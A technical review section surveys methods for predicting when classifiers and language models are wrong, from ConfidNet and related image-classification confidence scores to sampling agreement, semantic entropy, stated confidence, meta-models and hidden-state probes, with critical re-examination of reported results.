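ConfidNet came first in every row of the results table, but most of its AUROC gains are small. On CIFAR-10, the share of pairs in which an incorrect prediction scored higher than a correct one fell from 8.5% to 7.9%, and MC dropout did almost as well.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, repeated the image experiments five times. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 91.18% to 92.05%, with a spread of about 0.3 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than MC dropout (87.17% against 86.71%) but a worse AURC (0.108 against 0.101), mainly because averaging over dropout also made the classifier more accurate.

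Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, compared a learned TCP with softmax confidence on ordinary classifiers and found bigger gains on three of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 89.22% to 92.92% and AUPR-Error from 51.99% to 71.55%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, AUROC barely changed and AUPR-Error fell slightly.

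### Too few errors to learn from

A failure predictor needs examples of failures, and a classifier that fits its training set provides few. This probably explains why the TCP worked better than more direct targets. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels with binary cross-entropy loss, AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 was 47.95%, compared with 49.94% for the TCP. Focal loss gave 47.76%, and a loss that directly penalizes wrongly ordered pairs gave 44.04%. The methods ranked the same on SVHN, with smaller differences. When nearly every label is "right", the labels provide little information, but the TCP still distinguishes an image that the classifier barely got right (0.55) from an easy one (0.99).

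Corbière and colleagues held out a tenth of the images and trained the auxiliary network on them, because the classifier makes errors more often on images it has not seen. The table gives AUPR-Error averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet, trained on the training set | ConfidNet, trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-hidden-layer network | 47.25 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
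| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.08 | 45.45 | 31.90 |
| SVHN | 46.20 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

When trained on held-out images, ConfidNet did worse than plain softmax confidence in the first three rows. The MNIST classifiers are more than 97% accurate, so they make fewer than 180 errors on 6,000 held-out digits. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 95.56% accurate on its training images but only 65.96% accurate on held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images and 1,700 on 5,000 held-out images. These totals are similar, and the held-out errors were probably more like the ones the classifier makes on new images. Holding out more images would provide more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

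Fine-tuning the copied encoder also helped, raising ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on CIFAR-100 from 71.30%, the same as the softmax figure, to 73.55%. On MNIST, the new layers alone accounted for most of the improvement. The frozen features of an image classifier therefore don't always contain usable information about errors beyond what the softmax output provides.

Tsiligkaridis addressed the imbalance by changing the loss. He added a penalty that applies when an error's score is well above 1/K or a correct prediction's score is below roughly that value. He also added a weight that can make errors count more, but he set it to 1 in his experiments, which gives errors no extra importance. He replaced the classifier too, using one that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The combination had the best AUPR-Error on all four datasets, but the new classifier makes different errors, so the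 result cannot be attributed entirely to the confidence network.

### Other designs

Jiang and colleagues' Trust Score, one of ConfidNet's baselines, uses distances to training examples instead of a second network. The score is an image's distance to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the predicted class. A low score means that the training examples around the image have different labels from the one the classifier predicted. In Corbière and colleagues' tests, Trust Score beat softmax confidence on MNIST with the simplest network but fell behind it on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 88.47%. They suggest that distances become less meaningful when images have many dimensions. Searching for neighbours is also slow on large datasets.

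Other methods train the confidence score and the classifier together. DeVries and Taylor add a branch that outputs a confidence c. During training, the network can obtain part of the correct answer by lowering c, at a price. If p_y is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−log(c · p_y + 1 − c) − λ · log c

As c falls, the first term shrinks because the network receives more of the answer, while the second term grows. The network therefore minimizes its loss by lowering c on images it would otherwise get wrong. DeVries and Taylor designed the branch to detect out-of-distribution images, but its output can also serve as a failure score.

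SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, has one output for the class and another for whether to accept the prediction. It minimizes the average loss on accepted images and adds a penalty if coverage, the fraction of images accepted, drops below a chosen target. A third output, used only in training, classifies every image so that the network doesn't learn its features from the accepted ones alone. Each network is trained for one coverage target, so an operator who wants a different target may need a new network.

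Deep Gamblers treats classification as a bet. The network divides its money among the K classes and a reserve r, and the share p_y that it bets on the correct class y pays o times the stake. The loss is −log(o · p_y + r). If no class has more than a 1/o chance of being correct, the best strategy is to keep everything in reserve, so r can serve as a score for doubt. With o = 2.2, the network should bet only if some class has more than about a 45% chance. This is close to Chow's rule, with the payoff in place of the rejection penalty.

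All these designs need access to the classifier's training or its features. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) needs only a set of images labeled by whether the classifier got each one right. The images come from a held-out part of the classifier's training data, and a separate network (ResNet-50) learns to predict the labels directly from them. Once trained, this network can flag a likely mistake without running the classifier.

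Totakura and Chakraborty used weak classifiers, with accuracies of 64% on CIFAR-10, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on SVHN, so that there would be many errors. On the 80% of CIFAR-10 images ranked most likely to be classified correctly, accuracy was 78.76% when the ranking used softmax confidence, 80.07% with MetaErr and 81.10% with the average of the two. The last figure can't be right if the classifier's overall accuracy is 64.08%, as reported, because even a perfect ranking would give at most 64.08/0.8, or 80.1%. Reported accuracies also exceed the possible maximum on the other two datasets, so the results are weak evidence that MetaErr improves on softmax confidence or that averaging helps.

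### The benchmark of 2022

ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, and DeVries and Taylor's branch solve similar problems in similar ways, but Jaeger and colleagues were the first to compare them. Their benchmark also included plain softmax confidence, the largest logit, the entropy of the softmax output, and several scores based on 50 runs with dropout. The classifiers were convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that they had pretrained on a large image collection. For the transformers, they also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

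The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), tissue slides from cancer patients (CAMELYON) and everyday objects in broad categories (BREEDS). Besides ordinary test images, Jaeger and colleagues used three kinds of shift:

- New varieties of known classes, such as unfamiliar breeds, or images from other cameras and hospitals.
- Fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths.
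- Images of classes the classifier had never seen, some similar to the training classes and some unrelated.

The table gives a selection of their AURC values for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax | MC-dropout softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers reserve | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
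| iWildCam, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

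Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. ConfidNet had the most uneven results, more than doubling the AURC on iWildCam but halving it on CAMELYON. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the study reproduced ConfidNet's AUROC advantage over dropout-averaged softmax, but the more accurate dropout classifier again had the lower AURC.

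ConfidNet beats single-pass softmax in five of the nine rows, and both it and Deep Gamblers do much better on the ordinary CAMELYON images. Some of the strength of the "softmax baseline" also comes from dropout averaging, which takes 50 runs per image. Still, the learned scores are inconsistent enough that choosing any of them before seeing the results would be a large risk. The Deep Gamblers loss was useful even when the reserve was ignored. Networks trained with it and scored by dropout-averaged softmax had the lowest AURC of the convolutional networks on three of the six ordinary test sets.

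Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. A confident classifier's softmax probabilities are often so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, so different confidences become tied. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A new method could appear to beat softmax by several points only because its scores avoid the rounding.

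### Later evidence on the softmax baseline

When Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark with a different metric, AUGRC, they still found that no method consistently beat softmax confidence. ConfidNet ranked last of 13 scores on both versions of iWildCam but first on the shifted CAMELYON images.

Learned scores did better in a later benchmark. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on classifiers trained with the ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor, and Deep Gamblers methods. For ordinary errors on convolutional networks, the groups of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best included learned confidence scores, softmax confidence and an entropy score. But the four datasets (CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) all consist of small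 photographs, and none is like iWildCam, where ConfidNet had failed.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On clean images, this consistency score had a lower average AUROC than softmax confidence in every family of models. For frozen convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057, and the score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Their explanation is that a small change can flip the prediction only if the top class has a small lead in the logits, which softmax confidence already reflects. The score was useful when something had distorted the confidence itself. With one strength of adversarial attack, it separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than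 guessing.

Researchers have also tried to improve the classifier's own confidence. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) uses FMFP, a method from Zhu and colleagues, as a leading baseline. FMFP averages the classifier's weights over training and favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Its confidence score is the ordinary softmax probability, with no second network. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) accepts Jaeger and colleagues' finding about softmax and uses a model pretrained on pairs of images and text.

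### From class lists to free text

The TCP has no direct equivalent for a language model that answers in free text, because such a model has no fixed list of K answers and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Its two natural replacements are a correctness label for each answer and a success rate over repeated samples.

The success rate is closer to the TCP, which is the chance that a class drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities is correct. In the Suez Canal example, the success rate is 0.80 because 80% of the model's answers give the right year. The 1/2 guarantee also carries over: if a question has a single correct answer and the success rate is above 1/2, the model's most common answer, counting all its wordings together, must be right. The 1/K guarantee has no counterpart because the number of possible answers isn't fixed.

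However, a success rate describes the question, and an application usually has to judge one answer. If the model writes "1859", that answer is wrong even though the success rate is 0.80. A predictor trained only to estimate success rates from the question would give "1859" and "1869" the same score. A correctness label distinguishes them and needs only one sampled answer per question, but it doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or just lucky. Corbière and colleagues found such labels less effective than the TCP when errors were scarce. Errors are less scarce when language models answer hard questions. In Huang and colleagues' test of factual knowledge, for instance, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B got more than half of the answers wrong.

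## What can be predicted from a language model's outputs alone?

A failure predictor can use the text of an answer, the probabilities of its tokens, other answers to the same question, and the model's stated confidence. None of these *output signals* requires reading hidden states, so many of them also work on commercial models available only through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies. The signals require very different amounts of computation. The model produces token probabilities as it generates an answer, while sampling and comparing ten answers takes more than ten times the computation of generating one.

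### Token probabilities

The usual score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, or the negative logarithm of that mean, which equals the average of −log p_j over the tokens j. This average is lower for more confident answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also tried the maximum of −log p_j, which depends only on the least likely token. One improbable date in a 30-token sentence hardly changes the average but can determine the maximum.

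Entropy uses the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written as well as the one it wrote. At position j, with w running over the vocabulary, it is

H_j = −Σ_w p_j(w) · log p_j(w)

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.6 and one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the remaining 0.4 is instead split evenly among forty tokens, the entropy is 2.15 nats, although the chosen token's probability is the same.

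Manakul and colleagues tested these scores on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Token probabilities picked out the accurate sentences with an area under the precision-recall curve of 54%, compared with 27% for a random order. Entropy over the five most likely tokens did somewhat worse, as did probabilities from LLaMA, which they tried as a substitute for when the original model's probabilities are unavailable.

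### Asking the model

*Stated confidence* is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence. It requires only a few extra tokens. The number is generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities, and many models write almost the same number every time.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model its own answer as a "proposed answer" and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. *P(True)* is the probability the model then gives to "(A)". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, even for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks, but less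 on code and maths.

Neither stated confidence nor P(True) is reliable across models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Four had average stated confidences of 95% to 99%, with AUROCs not much better than chance. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 88.9%, with an AUROC of 0.812. P(True) helped some of the other models but reduced Gemini's AUROC to 0.507.

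Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored stated confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Always stating 50% gives 0.25 under the usual definition. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. The Brier score also rewards accuracy when a model is confident, so these results don't separately measure how well the confidence ranks answers.

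How well a model's stated confidence predicts failure also depends on when the model states it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics was 0.500 when the model stated its confidence before solving a problem and 0.791 when it did so afterwards, each with an uncertainty of about 0.09. The gains were modest for factual recall, perhaps because writing down a remembered fact gives the model little new to check.

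*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged other text, their verdicts matched their stated confidence better than their predecessors' did, although a verdict and a stated confidence can both be wrong even when they match.

### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The answers should mostly agree if the model has learned the fact well, and are likely to differ if it is making something up.

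SelfCheckGPT applies this idea to each sentence of a longer answer. In one version, a language model reads each of N sampled passages and decides whether it supports the sentence. Let x_n be 0 if sample n supports it, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. The sentence's score is

S = (1/N) · Σ_n x_n

A higher score means a more doubtful sentence. The other four versions replace the language model with a measure of text similarity, a question-answering system, a simple word-sequence model fitted to the samples, or a classifier trained to recognize contradictions. Manakul and colleagues used 20 samples and found that the approach detected false sentences better than token probabilities did. However, it takes a lot of computation. Checking a passage of average length, eight sentences, with the language-model version requires generating 20 extra passages and making 160 comparisons.

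For short answers, the agreement score can simply be the share of samples that give the same answer. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question x.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. Either a general language model or a smaller classifier trained on implication can decide this.
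3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) · log P(c | x)

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and found that it works about as well.

Suppose five samples for the Suez Canal question are "1869", "In 1869", "It opened in 1869", "1859" and "1854". The first three form one cluster and the others are alone, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

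SE = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) = 0.95

Counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible value for five samples. It would still give 1.61 if all five samples said 1869 in different words, though the semantic entropy would be 0. Semantic entropy has one value per question, so "1869" and "1854" both get 0.95 here. The agreement share is 0.6 for "1869" and 0.2 for "1854", which makes it more useful for judging a particular answer.

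The clustering can also go wrong. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering step treated these as different meanings because the year doesn't imply the day, so a correct answer looked doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. With ten samples per question, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for current models.

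Agreement between a model's sampled answers is a poor signal of correctness when the model keeps repeating the same error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about pairs of similar scientists in which a familiar association can point to the wrong one. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which both measure agreement, had AUROCs of 0.580 and 0.528 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, where 0.5 is chance.

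### An audit of an on-device model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, compared low-compute signals with sampling on Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. Its API returns text but no token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for free-form answers to trivia questions and grade-school maths problems.

| Signal | Trivia | Maths |
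|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so there was little variation to rank answers by. When the API forced replies into a fixed structure, the average was nearly the same, and the AUROC on a larger set of factual questions was 0.471.

Pandey and colleagues also trained classifiers on 15 features that a user could see in a single answer, such as its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. On 3,019 confident answers, 72% of which were wrong, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.548 and boosted trees had 0.566. Combining the features helped little because none of them contained much information.

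Agreement among samples was much more useful, but it required withholding many answers. When the model answered all 103 factual questions, it got 44 right (43%). With a rule that withheld an answer when five samples disagreed too much, it answered 29 questions (28%) and got 24 of those right (83%). On 76 questions with false premises, where the model should decline to answer or correct the premise, the rule reduced confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%. Generating five answers takes about five times the computation, which matters on a battery-powered device, although running them in parallel shortens the wait.

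### Combining signals in a meta-model

A *meta-model* is a failure predictor that takes several signals as inputs. A developer computes the signals for each labelled answer, fits a classifier to the answers to some questions, and tests it on the answers to others. All answers to a given question should go in the same set, training or test, or the classifier could do well by memorizing which questions are hard.

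The classifier is usually simple. Suppose a logistic regression learns

P(right) = σ(−2.5 + s + 3.5 · a)

where s is the stated confidence as a fraction and a is the share of samples that agree with the answer. If the model states 95% for every answer, then in the five-sample example "1869" gets 0.63 and "1859" gets 0.30. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They can learn combinations that a weighted sum cannot, for example that length matters only for maths problems. Unlike semantic entropy, either kind of classifier requires labelled answers.

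The approach predates today's large language models. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, applied it to BERT, which answered questions by selecting a span of text from a passage. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another dataset. The same softmax confidence corresponded to different accuracy on the two datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other questions.

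Their failure predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, so none of its training questions came from the unfamiliar half of the test. The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of datasets.

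| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% |
| Softmax confidence, BERT also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% |
| Failure predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Failure predictor trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% |

Much of the predictor's gain seems to come from recognizing unfamiliar material. Without passage length, which differs between datasets, coverage fell to 51.7%. The predictor also had almost no advantage when the test questions came only from SQuAD or only from the other dataset. When examples from the actual test dataset were available, training BERT on them and using its softmax confidence worked better.

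Some of the remaining "errors" were labeling mistakes. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors from one pair of datasets and found that 62% were acceptable answers that the exact-match rule had rejected.

### Predicting moderation errors

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used a meta-model to decide which content-moderation verdicts a person should review. Their prompts required a single digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the policy was unclear. Because each verdict is one token, it can't be worded in different ways, and its probability works like an image classifier's softmax confidence.

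The classifier was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, followed by Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Its inputs were statistics of the digit's probability distribution (such as the highest probability, the gap between the top two and the entropy), the stated confidence, and whether the language model had answered 2 or 3.

Bachar and colleagues tested it on English texts and on short videos in 12 languages. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best single score among softmax confidence, the top-two gap and entropy.

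| Base model | Text: best single score | Text: meta-model | Video: best single score | Video: meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
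| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | not tested | not tested | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On text, the meta-model improved the ranking for all seven models, though hardly at all for GPT-4o. On video, it improved the ranking for three of nine models and made it clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its inputs included the single scores, so it could have matched any of them by using that score alone. It had only about 800 training examples for video, compared with 3,500 for text, and Bachar and colleagues chose its settings for how well it flagged errors at a cut-off rather than how well it ranked. Each video test set had only 45 errors, so differences of a few points may be chance.

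They also estimated what escalation would save. With c_e as the cost of a missed error and c_r, about 0.64 times as much, as the cost of a human review, their formula is

cost = c_e · (errors missed) + (c_r − c_e) · (errors caught) + c_r · (right answers escalated)

For GPT-4o-mini on text, the reported cost is $127 for trusting every verdict, $132 for escalating by the best single score and $38 for the meta-model. But the formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because the first term already excludes the error and the second subtracts its cost again.

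Adding up the costs of reviews and missed errors gives a different result. The test set had 150 errors, so the $127 cost of trusting every verdict implies about $0.85 per missed error and $0.54 per review. The meta-model escalated 148 verdicts, which costs $80. Its reported F1 scores (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of cases found) imply that it missed 45 errors, which adds $38. The total of $118 is only slightly less than the cost of trusting every verdict. The same calculation gives about $207 for the best single score, so the meta-model was still much better at choosing cases for review.

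For GPT-4.1-mini, the reported $45 becomes about $138, which is more than the cost of no review. At these prices, escalation saves money only if at least 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. About 71% were wrong for GPT-4o-mini and 58% for GPT-4.1-mini. On video, the meta-model cost more than trusting every verdict for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, even by the original formula.

### Predicting failure from the question

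A predictor that uses only the question can act before the base model writes anything, so an application could send a risky question straight to a stronger model. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, based such a predictor on how surprising the model finds the words of the prompt. The *surprisal* of token t_i is

−log₂ P(t_i | earlier tokens)

A logistic regression or small neural network took as inputs the average and maximum of four measures over the sentence. The first was surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens (a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits). The others were the entropy at each position, a version of surprisal with a penalty for spread-out predictions, and a measure of how much each token helps to predict the next.

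The base models were Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which classified idioms, metaphors and similar expressions as literal or figurative. For Llama-3.1-8B on idioms, a neural network given only the average log-probability of the input flagged no errors correctly, so its F1 was 0%. F1 rose to 41% with the full set of sentence features and to 50% with features from the idiom and the words around it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding scores were 0%, 6% and 28%.

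The much higher scores for small models are less impressive than they look, because F1 can rise when a model is wrong more often. For Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset, F1 was 98.9% with both the simple baselines and the full sentence features. A predictor that flags every question would get the same score if the model were wrong 97.8% of the time. Mi and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have measured how well the predictors rank questions regardless of how often the model is wrong. The best features also depended on annotations marking the difficult phrase, and ordinary questions don't have these annotations.

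Like semantic entropy, input features are limited because they give every answer to a question the same score. P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues' estimate of whether a model knows the answer, is also based on the question but requires training on the model's internals.

### What closed APIs expose

Developers of commercial models decide which signals an outside predictor can use. The table lists what each method requires.

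| Signal | Required from the API | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens |
| P(True) | Probability of one token in a second reply | One short call |
| Sample agreement, discrete semantic entropy | Text, with random sampling | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities | Text and token probabilities | The same |
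| Surprisal of the input | Probabilities of the prompt's tokens | One pass over the prompt |

Access to token probabilities varies between models and changes over time. Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT partly because ChatGPT's API didn't return them. GPT-4's API didn't either when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used the discrete version of semantic entropy. OpenAI had added token probabilities by the time the paper appeared. Bachar and colleagues obtained the 20 most likely candidates for each generated token from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2 models they tested. Twenty candidates are plenty for a one-digit verdict, but they give only an approximation of entropy over the whole vocabulary.

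Mi and colleagues' method requires token probabilities for the prompt, so an API that returns them only for generated tokens is not enough. They suggest the method for models available only through an API, but tested it only on open-weight models. If an API returns only text, as Apple's does, a developer can still use stated confidence and repeated sampling, and can estimate P(True) by asking the model the true-or-false question many times and counting how often it answers "true".

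## How is a failure predictor trained on hidden states?

A developer who runs an open-weight model can save its hidden states as well as its outputs. The usual way to turn them into a failure predictor is to train a probe, in seven steps:

1. Choose questions with checkable answers, hard enough that the base model gets many right and many wrong, and collect its answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
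3. Save the hidden states at several layers and tokens as the model processes each question and answer.
4. Divide the questions into folds (separate groups) for training, validation and testing. Keep all answers to the same question in one fold, and do the same with questions about the same document.
5. For each combination of layer and token, standardise the states and fit a regularised logistic regression on the training folds.
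6. Keep the combination with the highest AUROC on the validation fold.
7. Measure its AUROC on the test fold.

Standardising replaces each number h_i in the hidden state by z_i = (h_i − m_i)/s_i, where m_i and s_i are its mean and standard deviation over the training answers. The probe then computes

P(right) = σ(w·z + b)

Let y_n be 1 if training answer n is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p_n be the probe's output. Fitting finds the w and b that minimize

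−Σ_n [y_n · log p_n + (1 − y_n) · log(1 − p_n)] + ‖w‖² / (2C)

The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, more strongly when C is small. Without standardisation, the penalty would fall hardest on numbers that vary little, because they need large weights to have any effect.

For a 4,096-dimensional state, the probe has 4,096 weights and one bias, or 4,097 parameters. Training it is quick compared with collecting the data. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used about 160 GPU hours, mostly to collect hidden states from six models. Training a probe on 10,000 saved states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

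Even a probe with only 4,097 parameters can overfit. It can fit almost any labels, including random ones, on up to 4,097 answers, so high accuracy on the training answers is little evidence that it will predict failures on new ones. As with a meta-model, all answers to the same question go in the same fold, so the probe can't score well just by recognizing questions it was trained on. Questions about the same document also need to share a fold because they have names and phrases in common.

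Choosing the layer on the test fold would inflate the reported AUROC. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent random error of about 0.02, the highest-scoring layer would look about 0.04 better than it is. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still exceed the difference between two methods.

### P(IK) and SAPLMA

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor of this kind called P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which estimates how often a model will answer a question correctly. They added an extra output to a model with 52 billion parameters, read it at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model, not just the new output.

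For the training targets, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The average loss for an estimate q is then

−(2/3) · log q − (1/3) · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 2/3. P(IK) therefore learns a success rate, much as ConfidNet learns the probability of the true class. On new trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.864 for predicting whether more than half of the samples would be right. That figure isn't comparable with AUROCs for single answers, which also depend on the luck of the draw. A success rate can also be high without much knowledge. If someone asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a random choice is right about three quarters of the time.

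*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trains a classifier, SAPLMA, on the hidden states of an unchanged base model. SAPLMA is a neural network that takes one hidden state as input and has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, with about 1.09 million parameters in total. Its training data came from true and false statements given to the base model, not answers the model had generated. Most of the statements came from tables of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the number with one from another row makes it false.

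The 6,084 statements covered six topics, and Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA each time on a topic they had left out of training. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network reached only 54% when given sentence vectors from BERT, a much smaller model.

To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels, and training accuracy fell from 86% to 62.5%. This shows that the real labels were much easier to learn than random ones. They also concluded that the network was too small to memorize the data, but a network with a million parameters could probably memorize about 5,000 random labels with enough training, and this one made only five passes through the data.

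SAPLMA was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. Three people labelled 245 of these, and about half were true. SAPLMA's best accuracy was 64%, with an AUROC of 0.76. Accuracy was low partly because SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Its ranking carried over to these sentences better than its threshold did, and when Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of them to choose a new threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

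### Which layer to read

The best layer differed between the two models Azaria and Mitchell tested, both of which have 32 layers. The table gives SAPLMA's average accuracy on the six left-out topics.

| Layer | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 71.1% |

The paper tested no layer below 16, so the best layer for Llama-2-7B could be earlier. For sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, the best layer was 28 instead of 20, and the paper has no good explanation for the change.

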